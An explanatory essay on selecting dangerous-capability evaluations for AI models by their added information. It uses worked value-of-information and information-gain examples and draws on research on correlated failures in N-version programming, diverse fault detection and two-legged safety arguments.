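# Choosing AI danger evaluations for the new information they add

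## What one more evaluation is worth

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Danger evaluations test whether a model could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent testing groups run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

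*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides evaluation into assessing capabilities, such as knowledge of chemical weapons, and assessing propensities, meaning how likely a system is to use its capabilities. It also says that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. One difficulty is that nobody observes a capability directly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that benchmark scores are treated as measurements but are actually inferences, each based on a theory, usually unstated, of what being capable at a task means. For example, if a model scores 80% on a chemistry quiz, someone still has to infer from that score whether the model could help a poisoner.

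*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses the term evaluation suite for a set of evaluations that serves one decision about risk, and it recommends starting from the decision and working backwards. Its running example is an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official worries that software developers who work inside critical infrastructure might use the system to attack that infrastructure. The critical skill is then moving from machine to machine inside a network, and the threshold is code that does so and causes damage 10% of the time. This reasoning leads to the danger hypothesis, a claim about the model that is either true or false and that the suite exists to test. Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that the aim is to build an experiment that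 gives "as much information as possible" about such a threat.

A team has time and money for only a small fraction of the possible tests, so once it has some results, it must choose which test to add next. One habit is to pick the test that looks best by itself, and to treat many agreeing results as strong evidence. The alternative is to consider how much each test would add to the existing results. The two approaches can lead to opposite choices, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

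### Likelihood ratios and shared errors

Suppose that one model in ten of a certain kind is dangerous, meaning that the danger hypothesis is true of it. A laboratory can run three tests. Quiz A is a set of written questions that comes out positive for 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Quiz B is another set of written questions with the same rates. Test C is a hands-on test in which the model has to carry out part of the work, and it comes out positive for 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones.

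The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the danger hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. On quiz A, the ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, for a positive and 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, for a negative. Multiplying the odds of danger by the ratio gives the updated odds. The odds start at 1 to 9, so a positive on A moves them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, and a negative moves them to 1 to 63, about 1.6%. Test C is weaker, with a ratio of about 2.33 for a positive and 0.43 for a negative.

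The likelihood ratios of two tests can be multiplied together only if the tests are independent once the truth about the hypothesis is fixed. If A and B met this condition, two positives would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 = 9, giving odds of 9 to 9, or an even chance that the model is dangerous. Many methods rely on this multiplication. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013), for example, estimates the value of a whole set of evidence at once. Twenty yes-or-no tests have more than a million possible combinations of results, and the paper's method avoids adding them all up by using weights of evidence (logarithms of likelihood ratios), which can be summed under the same condition.

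Two written quizzes are unlikely to meet that condition. A safe model that has memorised the textbooks will do well on both, even though it would be no use in a laboratory. This is called conditional dependence. The two tests tend to agree even among equally dangerous models, because they share causes of error. The example uses a crude version of this, in which quiz B copies A's result 90% of the time and is otherwise a fresh draw at its usual rates. Test C is independent of A once the danger state is fixed.

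If a model that has tested positive on A is dangerous, B will also be positive with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If the model is safe, that probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The conditional likelihood ratio, which is the ratio for the new result given the earlier one, is therefore 0.99/0.93, or about 1.06. A positive on B raises the probability of danger from 25% to 26%, whereas naive multiplication gave 50%. A positive on C after a positive on A keeps its full ratio of 2.33 and raises the probability to 44%.

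B can contradict A only when it is a fresh draw, so a negative B after a positive A has the full likelihood ratio of one seventh and lowers the probability to 4.5%. Someone who wrongly treats the quizzes as independent still interprets disagreements correctly, but misinterprets the results whenever A and B agree, which they do for 96% of models.

Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, study the same arrangement with two expert advisers in place of two quizzes. They hold each expert's accuracy fixed and vary only how the reports depend on each other. They call the experts diverse if their reports are not perfectly correlated, which means there is some chance that the experts disagree. Disagreement alone does not make a second source useful, since a coin toss would disagree with quiz A half the time and add no information.

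### The value of information

Whether a shift from 25% to 26% matters depends on what somebody is going to do about it. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, put a price on information in 1966. In the version that *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) sets out, the expected value of perfect information is the most a decision-maker would pay to learn the truth before acting. If the decision-maker is neutral about risk and counts losses and payments in the same unit, that price equals the expected reduction in loss. The same reckoning works for an imperfect test $T$. Write $L(a)$ for the loss from action $a$:

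$$\mathrm{VOI}(T)=\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)]-\mathbb{E}_T\big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)\mid T]\big]$$

The first term is the expected loss of someone who must choose now. The second is the expected loss of someone who chooses after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results.

In the example, the laboratory can apply safeguards or release the model without them. Applying safeguards means a loss of 1, and we assume for simplicity that they prevent the harm entirely. Releasing a dangerous model without them means a loss of 5. Safeguards therefore give the lower expected loss whenever the probability of danger is above 20%. With no tests, that probability is 10%, so the laboratory releases the model without safeguards and has an expected loss of 0.5.

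Quiz A is positive for 36% of models, and the laboratory adds safeguards to those at a loss of 1 each. The quiz misses dangerous models that make up 1% of all models, at a loss of 5 each. The expected loss is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41, compared with 0.5 without a test, so the quiz is worth 0.09. Quiz B has the same rates, so by itself it is also worth 0.09. Test C is positive for 34% of models and misses dangerous models that make up 3%, for an expected loss of 0.34 + 0.15 = 0.49, so it is worth only 0.01. A model that tests positive on C has a 20.6% chance of being dangerous, barely above the 20% at which safeguards become worthwhile. A perfect test would be worth 0.4, which is the most any suite can be worth.

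Judged this way, the quizzes rank far above the hands-on test. The ranking doesn't depend on the particular costs, either. Suppose a laboratory scrambled quiz B's results at random, reporting a positive as positive 23 times in 30 and a negative as positive one time in ten. The scrambled quiz would be positive for 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, exactly like C. So for a laboratory that will run only one test, B is at least as good as C for any prior probability and any pair of costs. Statisticians call this Blackwell dominance.

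But the laboratory already plans to run A. The quantity it needs is the incremental diagnostic value of the second test, meaning what the test is expected to add given the evaluations already in the suite:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(T\mid A)=\mathbb{E}_A\big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)\mid A]\big]-\mathbb{E}_{A,T}\big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)\mid A,T]\big]$$

With A and B together, the best policy is to apply safeguards only when both quizzes are positive. Both are positive for 34.02% of models, and the policy leaves 1.09% dangerous and unguarded, so the expected loss is 0.3402 + 0.0545 = 0.3947. Adding B therefore lowers the loss by 0.015. With A and C, the best policy is again to require two positives. These occur for 14.4% of models and leave 3.7% dangerous and unguarded, for a loss of 0.144 + 0.185 = 0.329. Adding C lowers the loss by 0.081, more than five times as much as adding B, so the order of B and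 C has reversed.

All of this extra value comes after a positive A, when a negative on the second test can withdraw the alarm. After a negative A, neither second test can raise the probability of danger close to 20%, so neither can change the decision. B's withdrawals are more likely to be correct, but B withdraws the alarm for only 2% of models, compared with almost 22% for C.

C is worth eight times as much alongside A as it is alone. Together they are worth 0.171, while their separate values add up to 0.10, so the two evaluations are complementary for this decision. Börgers, Hernando and Krähmer use a much stricter standard, calling signals complementary only if they raise each other's value in every decision problem.

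Quiz B can beat test C in every decision and still lose to it here because Blackwell's comparison assumes that the decision-maker has no other source of information. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) gives the condition under which one signal is worth more than another whatever else the decision-maker can see. Every result of the better signal must either reveal the truth or determine what the other signal's result would have been. Quiz B's results do neither. Very few real evaluations would meet this condition, so ranking tests in isolation, however carefully, cannot settle which one to add to a suite.

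A test's net value is its benefit minus the cost of running it. If each test costs 0.02, B is worth running alone but produces a slight net loss when planned alongside A, while C still has a net value of 0.061. A laboratory can also wait for A's result and run the second test only if A is positive. It then keeps the full benefit but pays for the second test only 36% of the time, which makes even B slightly worth running.

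The reversal also depends on how often B copies A. B's added value is 0.153 times the share of its draws that are fresh rather than copied from A. If B copied A less than about 47% of the time, it would add more than C, and the laboratory should choose the second quiz. Whether a different kind of test is the better addition therefore depends on how strongly the similar tests share their errors, which the laboratory should measure.

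### Information in bits

A laboratory cannot always write down its costs, and sometimes the people running a test do not know what decision it will serve. There is a measure for that situation. In 1956 the statistician Lindley borrowed Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, to compare experiments whose purpose is knowledge and not decisions. For a yes-or-no hypothesis with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

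$$H(D)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. At the example's prior of 10% it is 0.469. The expected information gain of a test is the fall in entropy it brings on average:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(T)=H(D)-\mathbb{E}_T\big[H(D\mid T)\big]$$

*Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows that this equals the mutual information between the hypothesis and the result, and notes that Bernardo gave the measure a grounding in decision theory in 1979, more than twenty years after Lindley proposed it. When earlier results are already in, the corresponding quantity is the conditional mutual information:

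$$I(D;T\mid A)=H(D\mid A)-H(D\mid A,T)$$

Both entropies here are averages over the possible results. Their difference is how much we expect the new test to reduce our uncertainty about the danger hypothesis, given the old test's result.

| | Quiz B | Test C |
|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Value added, planned alongside A | 0.015 | 0.081 |
| Bits alone | 0.103 | 0.044 |
| Bits added, averaged over A's results | 0.005 | 0.037 |
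| Bits added after a positive A | 0.013 | 0.090 |

The order reverses in bits as it did in losses. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives an equivalent way to compute the same numbers, which makes clearer why B does so badly. It starts with the uncertainty about a test's result and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew whether the model was dangerous. After a positive A, quiz B will be positive 94.5% of the time, so its result has only 0.307 bits of uncertainty. Of those, 0.295 would remain even for someone who knew the truth. The difference, computed before rounding, is 0.013 bits. An evaluation is redundant when the others largely predict its result, because it then has almost nothing to add. But a less predictable result isn't necessarily informative. After a positive A, C's result has 0.971 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.881 are noise.

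In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) similarly argues that any acceptable measure of an experiment's information is ultimately a measure of how much its likelihood ratio varies. After a positive result on A, B's ratio is 1.06 in 95% of cases. C's ratio is 2.33 in 40% of cases and 0.43 in the rest, so its result either multiplies or divides the odds by 2.33.

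An evaluation can add less information but be worth more to the decision. C provides slightly less information alongside A than alone (0.037 bits compared with 0.044), but its value for the decision rises from 0.01 to 0.081 because A has brought the probability of danger close to the threshold where the decision changes. The amount of information also depends on the starting probability. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates this with two medical-style tests whose information gain depends on how common the condition is. In the present example, the same test C provides 0.044 bits at a prior of 10% and 0.090 bits at 25%.

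At the other extreme, suppose only one model in a hundred were dangerous. A positive on A would raise the probability to 2.9%, and a positive on C after that would raise it to 6.6%. Both tests would still supply information, but their value for this decision would be zero because no combination of their results reaches the 20% bar. A laboratory might reasonably want the information anyway, for a later model or a different decision, but it should not count the tests as protection against this model.

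### Good's theorem, and how a redundant test does harm

Quiz B adds a small but positive amount of value. This is consistent with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence never has negative expected value for a decision-maker who uses it properly. Others had already asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if the one based on less was also correct for the evidence it took into account. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier answers to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

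The proof is short. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces it to the order of two operations. Let $g(k,j)$ be the contribution to expected utility from taking act $j$ in the cases where the result is $k$. Someone who sees the result can pick the best act for each $k$ separately and then add up. Someone who does not must pick a single act for all of them:

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

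In the example, safeguards contribute −0.36 when A is positive and −0.64 when it is negative. Release contributes −0.45 and −0.05 in the same two cases. A laboratory that knows A's result chooses the better option in each case, −0.36 and −0.05, for a total of −0.41. Without the result, it must choose one option for both cases, and the better total is −0.5 for release, against −1 for safeguards. The difference between −0.41 and −0.5 is the 0.09 calculated earlier. It is zero only when every possible result leads to the same act, or when the decision-maker is already certain of the result.

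Skyrms spells out the proof's assumptions. One is that running the test does not alter the thing tested. His counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello must keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. Another is that the decision-maker will update correctly and then choose the best act. Torsell adds Good's own condition that the cost of the evidence is negligible.

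So a redundant evaluation can do harm by taking up money and time, including the hours of specialists who could have built something else, or by being misread, which may be far worse. Suppose a missed danger causes a loss of 100 instead of 5. Safeguards are now the better choice when the probability of danger is above 1%, and the laboratory applies them at the outset, for a loss of 1. Two negative quizzes, read correctly, leave the probability at about 1.5%, so the safeguards stay. An evaluator who treats the quizzes as independent calculates 0.2% and removes the safeguards. The expected loss rises from 1 to 1.29, so the laboratory would have been better off without the second quiz, even though it was free and accurate.

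A fixed rule for acting on results can also destroy the value of a good test. Suppose the losses are as they were originally, but any positive result triggers safeguards. With A alone, the expected loss is 0.41. Adding B raises it to 0.425. Adding C raises it to 0.571, which is worse than running no tests, because the policy now imposes safeguards on more than half of all models. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that free information can hurt a decision-maker who must act on it, but not one who may ignore it. The finding applies to decision-makers who have a range of probabilities and judge options by the worst of them. A laboratory that adds a test therefore has to revisit its rule for acting on results.

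Philosophers have challenged the theorem itself. Skyrms points out that it fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, where an act can count as bad news about the world as well as a cause of what follows. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem is not a platitude and may be false, and that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. That advice matters for danger evaluations whether or not the theorem holds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the practical value of these tests depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override an accurate result. If no test result would change the release date, the tests have no value for the release decision.

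### An early formal model of danger testing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, were early in treating dangerous-capability testing as the purchase of information and working out the mathematics. They place danger on a single scale $y$, from mild to severe. An AI system has a true level $y_t$ that nobody sees, and the estimate $\hat y$ is the highest level that any test detects. A function $r(y)$, the test sensitivity, describes how good the suite is at detecting danger at each level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level $y$ is then

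$$F(y)=\exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

This is the chance that every test between $y$ and the true level detects nothing. Greater test sensitivity in that range makes a serious underestimate less likely.

The formula gives two measures of failure. Bias is how far the estimate falls below the truth on average, and it settles at about $1/k$ when the sensitivity $k$ is constant. Lag is how far AI progress runs past a danger threshold before the tests detect the crossing. In one illustration, danger rises by one unit per period on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is at 5. The expected lag is 1.5 periods for one suite and 0.5 for another with four times the sensitivity, and even the weaker suite misses the crossing altogether less than 10% of the time. Bova and colleagues then let testing nearly stop above level 6, as it might if nobody had the money to build harder tests.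 With that change, the stronger suite misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker one 40%.

If all the effort instead goes into tests beyond the threshold, the suite tracks the approach to the threshold poorly, and the crossing comes as a surprise. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should split a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe levels. They also find that starting late is expensive, because evaluators must then spend more in less time and know less about which levels of danger to test for.

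In the 2024 model, a new test for a level below the current estimate is redundant because the estimate can only go up. This follows from the large assumption that tests never raise false alarms, which Bova and colleagues adopt to keep the mathematics manageable. In the example of quizzes A and B and test C, the second test was valuable only because it withdrew false alarms, and the 2024 model cannot account for that.

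Bova and colleagues also assume that when evaluators add a test at some level of danger, its results are independent of those of the old tests at that level. Under that assumption, quiz B would be worth 0.153 beside A, ten times its actual 0.015, and would seem more useful to add than C. They say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that it is hard to infer test sensitivities from real evaluations. Their model doesn't establish how much tests of the same thing tend to fail together, which is an empirical question.

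## Combining different methods of finding software faults

Since the 1980s, software engineers have measured how often similar checks fail together. They began with N-version programming, which researchers first proposed in 1978 as a way of making programs safer. Separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The Airbus A310 used a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg.

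If two versions of a program each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail together on only one input in a million. Some engineers proposed relying on this during testing as well, by running two versions on a huge number of cases and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed. This would save the work of finding the right answers by other means. An evaluator makes the same inference when they treat the agreement of many danger tests as strong evidence.

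### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first experiment designed to test the assumption directly. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

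Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. By chance, the expected number of shared failures for that pair was less than one.

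The programmers had independently made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several faults in common with others.

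The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only the statistical independence of failures. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail.

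Cost used to limit the use of N-version programming. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. If the same model writes all of them, a misinterpretation of the specification could appear in every version.

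### Average miss rates and covariance

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to program for than others. Aircraft control software, for example, is more likely to fail during a landing in wind shear than during level flight in calm air. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. This happens even if the teams never communicate and the versions fail independently on any particular input.

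*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies this idea to a single program that engineers check in more than one way, for example by reading the code and by running it. Call two such methods A and B, and let $\theta_A(i)$ be the probability that method A misses fault $i$. If we pick a fault at random, with common faults more likely to be picked than rare ones, A's average miss rate is $\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]$.

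The model assumes that for any particular fault, A's chance of missing it does not depend on whether B has missed it. The probability that fault $i$ escapes both is therefore $\theta_A(i)\,\theta_B(i)$. Averaging over faults gives

$$P(\text{A and B both miss})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B]=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The second step uses the definition of covariance. The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Someone who assumed independence would calculate only the product of the averages, so the covariance is the error in that calculation.

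Now suppose the engineers apply A twice, with a new set of random test inputs or a new person reading the code. The covariance of A with itself is its variance:

$$P(\text{A misses twice})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta_A)$$

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all faults are equally hard for A to find. Assuming independence therefore overstates the benefit of repeating any realistic method. With two different methods, the same assumption can overstate or understate the benefit of combining them.

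Suppose a program has two equally common types of fault. Method A misses 10% of one type and 90% of the other, and method B does the reverse. Each method misses half of all faults on average, so 25% would escape two checks if the checks missed faults independently. But each method's miss rate has a variance of 0.16 across the fault types, so applying A twice lets 25 + 16 = 41% of faults escape. The covariance between the two methods' miss rates is −0.16, so applying each method once lets only 25 − 16 = 9% escape. A alone would need seventeen rounds to let fewer faults escape than one round of each method.

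The second method doesn't have to be as good as the first. Suppose B were a poor method that misses 95% of the faults A usually finds and 40% of the faults A usually misses. It would miss 67.5% of all faults, far more than A does, but running it after A would leave only 23% undetected, compared with 41% after a second round of A.

Repeating one method can be better than mixing two if that method is much more effective. If B missed 10% of one type of fault and 20% of the other, while A missed 90% and 80%, applying B twice would miss 2.5% of faults and applying each method once would miss 12.5%, even though the covariance would be negative. Littlewood and colleagues prove that when two applications of A are exactly as effective as two applications of B, mixing is always better unless the methods have identical miss rates for every fault. With more than two methods, and similar assumptions about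 their being equally good, it is best to spread the effort as evenly as possible, so five checks drawn from three methods should be split two, two and one.

They also show that the same algebra holds when each fault is weighted by how many failures it causes. This matters because a method that finds many trivial faults may improve reliability only slightly.

### The railway signalling data

Littlewood and colleagues tried the model on data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test programs by running them. The psychologists planted eight faults in each of two programs, using mistakes that signalling engineers had made. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. The share of checkers who missed a fault estimates $\theta$ for checking that fault, and the share of testers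 who missed it estimates $\theta$ for testing.

Some faults were much easier for one group to find than for the other. In the second program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

| Share of faults expected to escape | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
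| Checking once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Checking twice, if misses were independent | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Checking was the better method in both programs, but one round of each method was better than two rounds of checking. This was true in Program 1 even though the covariance was slightly positive, because the covariance was much smaller than the variance of checking.

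The last two rows of the table show why assuming independence is dangerous when choosing tests as well as when interpreting them. If independence held, the best plan would always be to repeat the method with the lowest average miss rate. An engineer who assumed this would have wrongly chosen a second round of checking for both programs.

Sixteen faults is a small sample, and the covariance changed sign between the two programs, so there is little reason to expect these numbers to apply elsewhere. Littlewood and colleagues suggest estimating miss rates for classes of faults, since an individual fault may never turn up again. They divided the sixteen by whether the fault involved a particular kind of route label. Testers were better at finding the faults that did, and checkers were better at finding the others.

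They then predicted the results for a new program with equal numbers of faults in each class. Testing twice let 19.2% of faults escape, slightly fewer than the mixture's 19.4%, although the covariance was negative. But class averages ignore the differences between faults in the same class, and Littlewood and colleagues note that this makes repetition look too good. When the miss rates for individual faults are used instead, the mixture does better, letting 19.5% escape compared with about 23.4% for testing twice. Evaluators who group dangers into broad categories with one average score each could make the same mistake.

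### When one instrument confirms more than two

The fault model assumes that the miss rates are known. But often nobody knows whether a test works at all, and then there is a serious argument for repeating the test.

Philosophers of science call the opposing view the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. In 2002, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that this is not always true. In their model an instrument is reliable with probability $r$, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the truth is. Suppose two positive reports come in. If they come from the same instrument, and it tests the hypothesis directly, their joint likelihood ratio is

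$$\frac{r+a^2(1-r)}{a^2(1-r)}$$

If they come from two separate instruments of the same type, whose reliability is independent, it is

$$\left(\frac{r+a(1-r)}{a(1-r)}\right)^2$$

Two instruments confirm the hypothesis more than one does only if $(1-a)(1-r)$ is less than one half, where $r$ is the probability that an instrument is reliable and $a$ is the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report. One instrument does better when both probabilities are low.

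For example, suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and is otherwise a randomiser that gives a positive 10% of the time. One positive report has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Two positives have a ratio of 12.25 if they come from separate instruments and 26 if they come from the same one. They would raise the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 58% in the first case and to 74% in the second. A randomiser would produce two positives in a row only 1% of the time, so a second positive from the same instrument is good evidence that it works. With two instruments, each could still be a randomiser that happened to come up positive once.

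This comparison is about reports that have already come in and agree. Someone choosing a test also has to average over possible disagreements, and whether one instrument or two is more informative then depends on the hypothesis's starting probability. In this example, at a starting probability of 10%, two reports from one instrument provide 0.051 bits of information on average, compared with 0.042 from two instruments. At 50%, two instruments are slightly better, with 0.099 bits compared with 0.093. So the objection also applies to choosing tests, at least for some hypotheses.

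Its weak point is the randomiser. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, points out that scientific instruments don't usually go wrong by giving random answers. If an economist calculates a correlation from the wrong data and then runs the same command again, they will get the same wrong number. Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a hidden bias in the equipment. If the team had rerun the experiment with an identical set-up and got the same result, nobody would have been much impressed, since any bias would have been there both times.

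Claveau therefore replaces the randomiser with a biased source, which always gives the same answer regardless of the truth. A second positive from the same source then adds no evidence, and fully independent sources always provide stronger evidence than fully dependent ones. In the numerical example, the likelihood ratio stays at 3.5 however many positives one instrument gives, while positives from two independent instruments still raise it to 12.25.

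The variety-of-evidence thesis is still in doubt, because real sources are usually neither fully dependent nor fully independent. When Claveau modeled sources as partly independent, a little more independence sometimes reduced confirmation, though only when each source had less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. Claveau and Grenier then found failures even with sources that were probably reliable, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. They distinguish between using a different source and testing a different consequence of the hypothesis.

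In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable. The consequence it tests for occurs in a third of cases if the hypothesis is true and in 1% if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. If the same source then gives a positive report for a different consequence, the probability falls to 67%. Neither consequence was likely even if the hypothesis was true, so two positives suggest that the source gives positive reports regardless of the truth. Under Claveau and Grenier's formulas, a positive report from a second, independent source would instead raise the probability from 79% to 94% if it tested the same consequence, or to 93% if it tested the other one.

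Real instruments can be noisy and biased at once. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) models this, with reliable instruments that make random errors and biased ones that lean towards one answer without always giving it. This seems closer to an AI evaluation than an instrument that answers purely at random or always gives the same answer. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb. In the less favourable of their two versions, it gives the right direction for roughly three quarters of the possible parameter values. They note that this fraction is not a probability, because nobody knows which parameter values are common in practice.

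Stegenga and Menon (2017), whom Claveau and Grenier cite, call evidence dyssynergistic when it supports a hypothesis less in combination than separately. Safety engineers had already found a worked example of such evidence.

### Two-legged safety arguments

Regulators of safety-critical software sometimes ask for two separate arguments that a system is safe. For example, a British defence standard suggested a logical proof as one "leg" and statistical testing as the other. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much the second leg adds.

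In the model, the claim is that a system fails on at most one demand in a thousand, and two legs of evidence support it. For the testing leg, engineers run the system thousands of times and see no failures, using an oracle (a procedure that decides whether an output is correct). For the proof leg, they verify the program against its specification. Either the oracle or the specification could be wrong, and someone who misunderstood what the system should do may well have got both wrong, so the two legs can share a cause of error.

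In an example from Littlewood and Wright, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4%. Even the 4.5% is too optimistic. They describe the association between the two possible errors as positive, but the probabilities they used to get 4.5% make it negative. The oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, and only 38% of the time when the specification is right. With an equally strong positive association, which is the more natural assumption, their formula gives a doubt of about 9%. The second leg would then remove only about a quarter of the doubt.

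They also found cases in which good news reduces confidence. In one, an engineer starts out 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the proof to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

In this example, hardly any program is perfect, so a proof against a correct specification will nearly always fail. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof is therefore more than a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong, and wrong specifications are associated with unreliable systems. The proof raises the engineer's estimate of the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to nearly 4%.

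Passing tests can lower confidence in the same way. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 67%, because such a long run suggests that the oracle is missing failures. Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs behind these cases look unrealistic and leave open whether real experts would hold them.

This is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence never has negative expected value for someone who uses it properly. If the specification might be wrong, the engineer is better off knowing, and 96.7% is the right level of confidence given those starting beliefs. But a passed test does not always make a system look safer.

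### From software faults to dangerous models

The fault model can be applied to AI by treating each fault as a particular way a model could be dangerous. One model might be able to explain a harmful procedure, and another might be able to work out why someone's attempt at it failed. A written quiz may detect the first ability well and the second poorly. The covariance formula then gives the chance that two evaluations both miss a danger, and evaluators can weight each danger by the harm it would do.

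The formula also covers false alarms, which the fault model leaves out. An engineer can check in the code whether a reported fault is real, but an alarm from a danger evaluation is harder to confirm. In the earlier example with quizzes A and B, each quiz was positive for 30% of safe models. If the results were independent among safe models, both quizzes would be positive for 9% of them, but both were positive for 27.9%. The 18.9 percentage point difference is the covariance between the two results among safe models.

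In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers worked separately, at universities on opposite sides of the United States, but still made the same mistakes because they were solving the same problem. Two evaluation teams that start from the same description of a threat could easily make the same mistakes too, even if they work separately. Hiring a second organisation to write another quiz is probably less useful than having the first one try a different method.

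Measuring the covariance is much harder for AI than for software. The signalling study needed sixteen planted faults and more than sixty people. An evaluator would need a collection of models known to be dangerous in particular ways, possibly built for the purpose, and would have to see which evaluations missed which dangers. Results from ordinary models are a poor substitute because two evaluations may agree when they share an error or when they are both right, and it is hard to tell which without knowing which models are dangerous.

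A language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. The resulting error behaves rather like Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser, so repeating the test reduces it. A quiz that measures the wrong thing is more like Claveau's biased source and will be wrong every time. It makes sense to repeat an evaluation until the random variation is small compared with the difference that would change the decision, and then to switch methods.

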